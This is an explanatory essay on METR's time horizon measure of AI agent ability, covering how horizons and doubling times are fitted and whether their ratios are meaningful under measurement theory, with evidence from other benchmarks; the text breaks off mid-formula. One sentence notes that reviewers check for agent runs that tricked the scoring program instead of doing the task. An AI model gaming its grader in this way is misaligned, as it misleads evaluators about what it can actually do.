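# Task Time Horizons of AI Agents: Do Their Ratios and Doubling Times Mean What They Say?

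## What is a time horizon, and how is a doubling time computed from it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it work through a task in many steps. Its time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in human time, the time a skilled person needs for the task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on roughly half its attempts at tasks that take such a person an hour, more often at shorter tasks and less often at longer ones. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the horizon of the leading models doubles. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure for METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper first appeared in March 2025 as *Measuring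 AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

METR's researchers wanted one scale for models of very different ability. A benchmark usually reports the share of its questions that a model answers correctly. The best models soon answer nearly all of them, and the score then no longer distinguishes those models. A test that suits either GPT-2 (2019) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) is useless for the other. The time a task takes a human has no such upper limit. Richard Ngo had already suggested in 2023 rating AI systems by the length of time over which they outperform most human experts. In the post announcing their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR researchers added that agents often had the skill for each step of a job but failed to carry out a long series of steps.

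### The tasks and their human times

The first task suite held 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of a programmer's work, such as choosing a file or completing a word of code |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
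| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended research engineering in machine learning |

One SWAA task, which takes people three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files, one of which is named "run.sh". A nine-minute HCAST task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics processor code for a tool that tests trading strategies, with the goal of making the tool 30 times faster. One of the RE-Bench tasks is to repair a language model with scrambled internal word representations. A program scores every task, without a human judge.

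METR wrote the SWAA tasks because even the easiest tasks in the other two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, are too hard for the oldest models. GPT-3 failed every task in both. GPT-2 could not run in METR's setup, so METR assigned it zeros on both. The two models therefore succeeded only on SWAA's one-step questions, some of them multiple choice, and the early end of the trend depends on how well such questions represent very short pieces of real work.

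To find the human times, METR paid people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while software recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, too large an error for a two-second task. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

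The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary mean is 75. The geometric mean suits the data because times on the same task are roughly log-normal, so a baseliner is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean does.

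The calculation excludes people's failed attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. The researchers left out the failures on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it profitable to give up early.

Not every task time was obtained this way. On RE-Bench, the baseliners had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so all seven tasks count as eight hours. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. As the pseudonymous reanalyst ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the later calculation treats both measured and estimated times as exactly known.

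### From agent runs to a success curve

Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. METR places each model in a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, and gives it the same resources the baseliners had. In the original study, each agent made about eight attempts at each task. Agents now make six, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

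Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a passing threshold that represents human performance. On HCAST the threshold is the target the baseliners were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The result for each agent is a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate.

METR then fits a curve to this list. The model for the probability p that an agent succeeds at a task is

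p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time of the task, log is the natural logarithm, and h and β are two parameters fitted for the agent. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The same equation is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

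p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

With β = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The equation contains h and t only as a ratio, so going from one minute to two reduces an agent's odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. This follows from the choice of equation, so the fitted curve would have this property whatever the data.

Kwa and colleagues adapt item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests. A test designer normally infers the difficulty of a question from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead set the difficulty of a task equal to the logarithm of its human time, before any agent has tried it. This lets them express an agent's ability directly in minutes, but it assumes that human time is the right measure of difficulty for a machine.

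To find h and β, a program searches for the pair under which the observed passes and failures are most probable. A note that METR published in March 2026 gives the quantity to maximize as the sum over tasks of

w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where S is the agent's observed success rate on the task and w is the weight of the task. The weights are there because some tasks are near copies of each other. One family of HCAST tasks consists of making crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make the next. A task from a family of n tasks gets the weight 1/√n. Sixteen similar tasks then weigh a quarter each and four in total, against one for a task that has no relatives. This is a compromise between counting every task fully and counting every family once.

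Because h and β are fitted together, each affects the other, sometimes in odd ways. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon in March 2026, occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on such short tasks, so the fit accommodates them with a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Until March 2026 the calculation also penalized steep slopes, which METR came to regard as a mistake. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

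### Reading off a horizon

Once the fit has produced h and β, the horizon for any other success threshold follows from the odds equation. Put the desired p on the left and solve for t:

horizon at threshold p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.8. At p = 0.5 the bracket is 1, so the horizon is 60 minutes. At p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, and the exponent 1/β is 1.25. Since 0.25^1.25 is about 0.177, the 80% horizon is about 0.177 × 60, or 10.6 minutes. The same curve predicts success on about 75% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and about 25% of attempts at four-hour tasks.

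The agent in this example has a horizon of an hour at 50% reliability but only about ten minutes at 80%. This gap, a factor of 5.7, is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At 99%, the formula gives this agent a horizon of under 12 seconds, but that figure deserves little weight. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

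An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of some length might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half of them and never the others. METR describes the truth as lying in between. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks of this length, a second attempt will therefore end the same way as the first.

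### How uncertain a single horizon is

METR uses the bootstrap to compute an interval for each horizon. It randomly draws task families from the suite, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It draws with replacement, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the curve to the resampled data and calculates a new horizon. The original study repeated this 10,000 times. The reported interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons and indicates how much the horizon might have differed if METR had collected other tasks of the same general kind.

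The intervals are wide, and they get wider when the suite has few tasks left that the agent fails. For example, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). From May 2026, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the suite it was then using.

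However, the errors in different models' estimated horizons tend to go in the same direction, because all models face the same tasks. If a suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, the estimates will be too high for all models that can do tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

### From horizons to a doubling time

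Up to this point no dates have entered the calculation. The curve for each agent depends only on that agent's own attempts and on the human times, so a model's horizon would be the same whether its developer had released it in 2023 or in 2026. Dates come in at a second stage. Each frontier model, meaning one that was among the most capable at its release, becomes a point on a chart, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its horizon on the vertical one. Through these points METR draws a straight line by ordinary least squares:

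log2(horizon) = a + b × (release date).

With logarithms to base 2, one unit on the vertical axis is one doubling. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. If the line passes through 30 minutes at the start of one year and 120 minutes at the start of the next, it has risen by two units, so b is 2 and the doubling time is six months.

An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every human time in the suite were twice what it should be, every horizon would be twice too long, and the trend line would sit one doubling higher with the same slope. This matters a good deal for forecasts. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month of human work, which they count as 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, the trend would reach a month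 in 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8. The doubling time also depends on when companies choose to release their models, which does not affect any single horizon. A developer that holds back a finished model for half a year moves its point to the right and flattens the line a little, with no change in what the model can do.

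The original study covered twelve frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, the most recent model, had one of 110 minutes. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. As a rough check, 110 minutes is 3,300 times 2 seconds, or about 11.7 doublings between February 2019 and April 2025, which is one every 190 days or so. This is shorter than the fitted figure because it uses only the two end points, and o3 lies clearly above the line. The researchers took o3's position above the line as a sign that growth might have become faster since 2024.

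METR (2026) now estimates a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023, using an enlarged task suite called TH1.1. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer tasks and still finds exponential growth in some capabilities.

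### Whose hours these are

The hours in a time horizon are the human labour that an agent's success would replace, and the agent's own running time plays no part in the number. For example, the announcement of AXRP's interview with one of the paper's co-authors, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), says that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This does not mean that the model works alone for nearly five hours before it goes wrong. That mistake is common enough that METR addresses it first in the list of questions on its measurements page. MIT Technology Review also considers METR's original chart often misinterpreted, according to Newsroom America.

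The time an agent takes on a task can differ a lot from the time a person takes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write in a single pass what a programmer develops by trial and error, and partly because they need to look up less. An agent that works four times as fast as a baseliner finishes a two-hour task in thirty minutes, but the task still counts as two hours. Likewise, an agent that takes all night to finish a job a person could do in ten minutes has shown only that it can do a ten-minute task. METR doesn't publish running times because they vary too much with the company that hosts the model and the details of the setup.

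The baseliners started each task without knowing the project behind it, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need far less time.

A long task, in METR's sense, is a single piece of work that cannot be split into short tasks and done in parallel. An example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would keep a person busy for a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide them up and finish in an hour.

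## What would have to be true for "twice the horizon" to be a meaningful ratio?

A two-hour time horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. Readers of METR's chart usually also want to conclude that an agent with double the horizon is twice as good at something, and that agents improve by the same factor every few months. Whether these conclusions are justified depends on what kind of scale time horizons form.

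### Scales and the changes they allow

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years of debate, its 19 members still disagreed. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale was their test case, thought they were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how much one can change their numbers and still use them for the same purpose.

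The only way to convert lengths from one unit to another is to multiply them all by the same number, such as 12 to go from feet to inches. A six-foot plank is therefore twice as long as a three-foot plank in any unit. Stevens calls such a scale a ratio scale. It has a true zero, since zero feet is also zero inches.

To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, you multiply by 1.8 and add 32. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The ratio depends on the scale, so calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C is not meaningful. Equal differences stay equal on both scales. The step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. Stevens calls scales like these interval scales. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero and is a ratio scale, on which 20°C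 is about 1.04 times as hot as 10°C.

On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order counts, and any increasing function of the numbers would serve as well. (Stevens also has nominal scales, where numbers are mere names, like those on football shirts.)

He later added the log-interval scale, which allows values to be raised to a power and multiplied by a constant, so that x becomes s·x^r. For example, squaring turns 2, 4 and 8 into 4, 16 and 64. The ratios between successive values are still equal, but each has changed from 2 to 4. Taking logarithms turns such a scale into an interval scale, because log(s·x^r) = log s + r log x.

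Stevens remarked in 1959 that apparently nobody had ever used a log-interval scale. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, reply that physics has many that go unrecognized, and give density as an example. Suppose we know only which samples are heavier, such as that half a litre of mercury outweighs a litre of oil. We can assign a number to each substance and each volume so that multiplying the two orders the samples by mass. Squaring all the numbers would give the same order. Physicists fix the exponent by using the ordinary measure of volume, which makes density look like a ratio scale.

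By this reasoning, a statement about measurements is meaningful if no allowed change of scale can alter whether it is true. The mathematician Fred Roberts, quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, traces this test to *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) and to earlier work by Suppes. Narens and Luce caution that it is unclear when passing the test is enough to make a statement meaningful, but if a statement fails, its truth clearly depends on our choice of numbers as well as on the world.

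### Human minutes and machine ability

Stevens classified periods of time as a ratio scale and calendar dates as an interval scale, since the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000 in any useful sense. A time horizon is a period of time, and so is a doubling time, which is the difference between two dates.

"Agent A has twice the horizon of agent B" is meaningful as long as it is a statement about human time. It means that the tasks A has an even chance of completing take people twice as long as the tasks B has an even chance of completing. Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies every human time by 60, along with the geometric means and the horizons, so the ratio stays at two.

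We need evidence about how agents perform, not just measurements of time, to tell whether their ability, or the difficulty of tasks for them, has the same structure as the minutes.

Mental chronometry, the study of the mind through response times, has long faced the same problem of relating time to ability. Suppose that one person presses a button 200 milliseconds after a light comes on, and another takes 400. The times have a true zero, and one is exactly half the other. Quicker people also score somewhat better on intelligence tests on average. But it doesn't follow that the quicker person is twice as intelligent, because a correlation doesn't establish what curve connects speed to intelligence. Time horizons are a step further removed from ability, because they describe a machine's ability using the time people take to do tasks, whereas a reaction time comes from the person whose intelligence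 is in question.

### What happens to a doubling time when the scale changes

Suppose that the frontier time horizon follows its trend line exactly:

h = h₀ · 2^(d/T),

where d is the number of days since some starting date, h₀ is the horizon on that date and T is the doubling time. Let A be the quantity we would really like to know about, such as the agents' ability. What the trend implies for A depends on how A is related to h.

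If A is proportional to h, so that A = k·h, then A = k·h₀ · 2^(d/T). The constant k changes the height of the curve but not the doubling time, T.

If A is proportional to a power of h, so that A = k·h^b with b above zero, then

A = k·h₀^b · 2^(bd/T).

Ability A still grows exponentially, but its doubling time is T/b. METR's current estimate of T is 131 days, so ability would double every 262 days if b = 1/2 and about every 66 days if b = 2. The ratio of two doubling times does not depend on b, because both are divided by it. If the horizon's doubling time falls from eight months to four, the doubling time of A also halves.

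The exponent affects the doubling time. In METR's model, the odds that an agent succeeds at a task are (h/t)^β, where h is the agent's horizon, t is the task's human time and β is the slope. If all agents have a slope of 0.8, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. So if the horizon doubles every 131 days, the odds double every 164 days or so (131/0.8). Odds are as valid a measure as minutes. Suppes and Zinnes discuss a model of the same form for paired comparisons, in which each side's chance of winning is its "strength" divided by the sum of both strengths. The strengths are determined except for their unit, so they form a ratio scale. Both 131 and 164 days would therefore be correct doubling times for the same agents.

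If we add a constant, so that A = k·h + c, then A no longer doubles in a fixed time, but its gain in each period of length T is still double its gain in the period before.

If we know only that A increases with h, we can rank the agents by A but conclude almost nothing else. Suppose h grows exponentially over time. Then the logarithm of h rises in a straight line, h/(h + 60), with h in minutes, rises in an S-curve and levels off below 1, and 2^h grows much faster than any exponential. Any of these could be A, since all three put the agents in the same order. If the trend in h bends upward, a function that compresses the scale above the bend can straighten it and remove the acceleration.

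| Claim | Scale it requires | What happens on a weaker scale |
|---|---|---|
| A's horizon is longer than B's | Ordinal | There is no order left to compare |
| A's horizon is twice as long as B's | Ratio | On a log-interval scale, 2 becomes 2^b |
| The horizon grows exponentially | Log-interval | On an ordinal scale, growth can have any rising shape |
| The horizon doubles every four months | Ratio | On a log-interval scale, it doubles every 4/b months |
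| Progress has sped up twofold (the doubling time has halved) | Log-interval | On an ordinal scale, the speed-up can vanish or reverse |

All these claims are meaningful when applied to human minutes. When applied to ability, the claim that progress sped up twofold requires less than the claim that ability doubles every four months. The speed-up claim requires only that multiplying the horizon by a given factor is the same step in ability at every point on the scale. The doubling claim also requires a zero point for ability and a reason to set the exponent relating ability to the horizon at 1.

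### What zero minutes would mean for an agent

In METR's equation, an agent with h = 0 would have zero odds of success on every task, however short. METR has never observed such an agent. The weakest model in the original study, GPT-2, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and even a program that chose answers at random would get some of the multiple-choice questions right. A logarithmic axis also can't show a horizon of zero, because no number of halvings reaches it. The logarithm itself equals zero at a horizon of one minute or one second, depending on the unit, but that zero is arbitrary, like zero on the Celsius scale.

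None of this disqualifies the scale. Stevens points out that a ratio scale implies an absolute zero even if nobody can ever produce it, as with absolute temperature. In the formal theory of length, too, every object has a length above zero. But a physical law supports the zero of the Kelvin scale. Doubling the absolute temperature of a gas in a sealed container doubles its pressure, or very nearly. Time horizons so far have no comparable law, in which some other property of an agent doubles whenever its horizon does.

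Human task times also pose a problem near zero. Extending the original trend, with its doubling time of 207 days, back ten doublings from GPT-2 gives a horizon of about 2 milliseconds in 2013. People need roughly 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on, so no task has a human time of 2 milliseconds, and a horizon of that length would not refer to anything.

The same overhead can also shift the zero point for the tasks that do exist. If one second of every measured human time were overhead from reading the screen and moving the mouse, subtracting it would cut GPT-2's horizon from about two seconds to about one and leave o3's 110 minutes almost unchanged. The two models would then be one more doubling apart, and the average doubling time between them would fall from about 193 days to about 178. METR's special timing application keeps this overhead small, and it hardly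 matters for tasks of an hour or more, so the overhead barely affects doubling times computed from recent models alone.

### Joining tasks end to end

Stevens called his loudness scale a ratio scale because listeners could judge when one tone was half as loud as another. Narens and Luce object that intuition is not enough to establish a ratio scale. They work in representational measurement theory, the study of which non-numerical facts about objects would justify assigning them numbers of a certain kind.

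For length, the facts concern rods. We can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and we can join two rods end to end to make a third. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, write the goal as

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b),

where a ∘ b is the rod made by joining a and b, and f gives each rod its number. Such an f exists only if joining behaves properly. The order in which we join the rods must not matter, nor the order in which we group three of them. If a is longer than b, it must still be longer after we join an identical rod to each. Two copies of a rod must together be longer than one. We can test all of this with real rods. There are also two more technical conditions, one of which is that enough copies of a short rod will match or exceed any longer rod. If everything holds, f is fixed except for the choice of unit, and length is a ratio scale.

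Joining rods end to end determines the exponent. Two one-metre rods make a two-metre rod, and 1 + 1 = 2. The squares of these lengths are 1, 1 and 4, which put the rods in the right order, but 1 + 1 does not equal 4. One could keep the squares and replace addition with a more complicated rule, and Narens and Luce accept that there are always several numerical systems to choose from. Addition is by far the most convenient choice for rods.

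We can join tasks in this way if we measure them by how long a person works. Someone who spends an hour on one job and then an hour on an unrelated one has worked for two hours. But this only recovers the human minutes we already had, and doesn't measure how difficult the tasks are for an AI. Luce and Suppes describe the same problem with loudness. Combining physical stimuli only recovers the physical scale of intensity, which agrees poorly with what listeners judge to be half as loud.

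Under METR's definition, two unrelated one-hour tasks count as a one-hour task done twice, so joining them doesn't make a two-hour task. The parts of a genuine two-hour task have to depend on each other, and that makes the conditions for a meaningful ratio doubtful. Suppose an agent finds it harder to write a parser (a program that analyses the structure of text) than to build a web page. Now add the job of writing tests for that parser to both tasks. An agent that has just written the parser has already done much of the thinking, while one that has built the web page has to start from nothing. The combination with the harder first job might therefore be the easier one. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, that rate would provide a rule for adding task lengths.

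The physicist Norman Campbell, who sat on the British Association's committee, held that all basic measurement requires an operation like joining. Stevens disagreed, arguing that three suitable balances could be used to make a set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan. Suppes and Zinnes also see no special virtue in addition. The most convincing alternative, conjoint measurement, came in the 1960s. It studies how two factors that jointly produce a result trade off, as substance and volume do in determining mass. Narens and Luce list the conditions under which such trade-offs alone justify assigning numbers to both factors.

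This suits time horizons because success depends on two factors, the agent and the task. One condition, independence, is that an agent that does better than another on one task does better on all of them. METR's fitted curves can violate it, because each agent has its own slope. Suppose agent A has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1.5, and agent B has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.5. On ten-minute tasks, the curves give A a success rate of 94% and B 78%. On four-hour tasks, they give A 11% and B 41%. B has twice the horizon, yet someone with many ten-minute tasks should choose A. The two agents then have no single order of ability, so a ratio of their abilities has no meaning either. If all agents have the same slope, their curves never cross and independence holds.

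Even when all the conditions hold, conjoint measurement yields only a log-interval scale. In METR's equation, if we square every human time and every horizon and halve β, every predicted success rate stays the same, because (h²/t²)^(β/2) = (h/t)^β. No record of passes and failures could therefore show that an agent's ability is proportional to its horizon rather than to the square of its horizon. The exponent of 1 comes from measuring human time by the clock, much as the exponent of density comes from the ordinary measure of volume. We could instead use the odds of success to choose the exponent, which is how the same trend can have a doubling time of either 131 or 164 days. A twofold speed-up in the trend, however, could be a fact about the agents themselves.

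### Michell's objection

The argument so far has assumed that ability is a quantity and has asked only about its scale. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, the psychologist Joel Michell (1997) argues that psychologists have failed to test this assumption. In his view, the claim that an attribute is quantitative is a scientific hypothesis that may be false, and scientists should test it before building an instrument. Psychologists went straight to building instruments, helped by Stevens, who had defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Under that definition, assigning numerals by any rule counts as measurement. Michell looked up the definition of measurement in 44 books in a university's psychology library and found that 39 followed Stevens's pattern. None resembled the definition used in physics, where measuring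 something means finding its ratio to a unit.

The hypothesis could be false, because ability may not meet one of Michell's conditions, which is that any two different magnitudes differ by a third magnitude of the same kind. Three hours and one hour differ by two hours, which is also a length of time. It is much less obvious that the abilities of agents with three-hour and one-hour horizons differ by the ability of an agent with a two-hour horizon.

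An attribute can have degrees without being a quantity. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) gives the security of prisons as a possible case. We can rank prisons from less to more secure, but the differences between successive levels may not all be of the same kind. Alfred Binet, who created the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, said that the scale ranked "diverse intelligences" and did not strictly measure intelligence.

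The same suspicion applies to METR's task suite. Its shortest tasks call for recognising the right file among four, and its longest for hours of experiment and repair. Doubling the horizon from two seconds to four may therefore take a different kind of improvement from doubling it from four hours to eight. But the variety of the tasks does not prove this. Michell notes that ice, water and steam differ in kind, yet temperature rises through all three as a single quantity. He also does not require anyone to physically join abilities together to show that ability is a quantity, since the evidence that temperature and density are quantities is also indirect.

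Defenders of item response theory, the kind of statistics that METR adapted, answer that researchers routinely test their models against data. The simplest of these models, in which all questions have the same slope, is also close to a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement. This answer has some force, but such a test can only check the hypothesis that ability is a quantity together with the shape of the curve and the other assumptions. If the model fits badly, any of them may be wrong. Luce and Suppes go further and leave ability testing out of their subject because nobody has provided axioms for it.

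Part of the work that Michell asks for is feasible for time horizons. METR equates difficulty with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimate difficulty for AI from the agents' results on METR's 228 tasks, using a model that doesn't require a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The unit and zero of this difficulty are arbitrary, so it is at best an interval scale. They then test for "comparability", which means that equal ratios of human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty. This roughly holds over most of the range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the tasks hardly get harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten.

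Replacing the logistic curve with another S-shaped curve would change the size of these steps somewhat. The flat stretch is harder to attribute to the choice of curve, because equally difficult tasks remain equally difficult under every increasing transformation. Only a scale that magnified tiny differences specifically in that region could make the steps equal again.

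## Are tasks that take people longer also harder for AI?

A time horizon exists only if agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. If they did equally well on short and long tasks, the success curve would be flat and would not cross 50% at any particular length. Interpreting a ratio of horizons as a fact about ability also requires that equal ratios of human time be equal steps in difficulty for AI.

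### Software tasks

On METR's original 170 tasks, AI models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate across all the models they tested, then fitted a straight line to these averages against the logarithm of human time. The line accounts for about 80% of the variation in the averages (R² ≈ 0.8).

Part of this strong fit comes from combining very different collections of tasks. The SWAA questions take people at most 30 seconds, and every model from GPT-3.5 onward that METR ran on them got at least 95% right. The HCAST tasks start at one minute, and the same models' scores on them ranged from 1% to about 60%. The first version of GPT-4 scored 98% on SWAA, 23% on HCAST and zero on RE-Bench. Two clusters of points that lie far apart can produce a high R² even if the relation inside each cluster is weak. The high R² is therefore weak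 evidence of how well human time predicts success among, say, tasks of one to four hours. The original suite also had very few tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 LessWrong post, counts 14.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for models, and the variation is not just chance. Across the tasks, the success rates of two models correlate at a little over 0.7 on average, but much of that is because all models do badly on long tasks. To remove the effect of length, Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on each task was above or below what the model's time horizon predicted. These deviations still correlate between models, at 0.38 on average, so a task that is harder for one model than its length suggests tends to be harder for other models too.

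### Where length hardly matters

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR's researchers later looked for the same relation in other benchmarks. Before the main analysis, they decided to exclude any benchmark where the relation was too weak, meaning that for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. The average factor on METR's own suite is about 1.8.

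On video understanding benchmarks, where a model answers questions about a video, success was only weakly related to the video's length.

| Benchmark | How success changed with length |
|---|---|
| Video-MME | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes |
| LVBench | Length barely affected success |
| LongVideoBench | GPT-4o's score dropped by only 10% from the shortest videos to the longest (8 seconds to an hour), and models usually did worse on 8–15 seconds than on 15–60 seconds |
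| CG-Bench | GPT-4o-mini lost 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage (95% interval: a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 0.3) |

Gemini's success rate on Video-MME falls only slightly as videos get longer, and it reaches 50% only if the curve is extended far beyond the data, to videos of more than 1,000 minutes. That would be a "horizon" of more than 16 hours, but it doesn't show whether the model could do a 16-hour job.

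Even the length of the relevant segments of a video made little or no difference to how well GPT-4o-mini answered questions about it. METR looked at these segments separately because most of a long video may have nothing to do with the question. It ran the model on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, whose creators marked the segments that contain the answer.

A more serious objection is that a video's length doesn't measure how long people take to answer questions about it, since someone with a video player can skip to the right scene. METR found no readily available timings of people answering these questions. The results therefore show that a plausible substitute for human time can fail to predict how hard a task is for AI, but not whether human time itself would fail.

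The same reservation applies to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the marketplace Upwork, with the price paid for each. OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs than on the cheap ones. This surprised METR's researchers, since pay should roughly follow hours of work and the jobs seem similar to HCAST tasks. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the original paper's main authors still had no explanation. Clients also pay for rare expertise, which weakens the link between price and time, but it is unclear whether that is enough to explain the result.

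Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers directly how long their tasks take, which makes the evidence in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* harder to dismiss. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do, and kept the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned each task into concrete, self-contained assignments of about 150 words, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

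People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The graders also estimated how long each assignment would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the assignments had estimates of 25 hours or more. The study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 grades.

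About 60% of the answers passed. When a task took people ten times as long, the odds of passing fell by a factor of only 1.3, enough to lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the odds fell by a factor of 2.9 for the same tenfold increase, enough to lower a 60% success rate to 34%.

They also fitted separate curves for 22 groups of occupations. Success fell significantly with task length in 11 groups, and in the other 11 they could not distinguish the slope from zero. Legal work had the lowest pass rate, about 50%, yet longer legal tasks were not detectably harder than shorter ones. Computer and mathematical occupations had a slope close to the overall average and far flatter than METR's, so the distinction between software and other work does not fully explain why the studies differ.

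Several other explanations also fail to fully explain the difference in slope. METR's suite contains many trivial tasks that take a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones hardly changes the slope of its curve. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Combining models of different ability also flattens a curve, but the curves for individual models were mostly just as flat. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs often do not.

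The format of the assignments probably matters too. A model that writes 700 words from a complete description never has to open a file, run a program or recover from its own earlier mistake, and the graders only read the answer rather than putting it to use. Mertens and colleagues describe how this could produce a flat curve. Suppose that an assignment with human time T contains N critical steps that must all go right, and that

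N = N₀ · T^γ.

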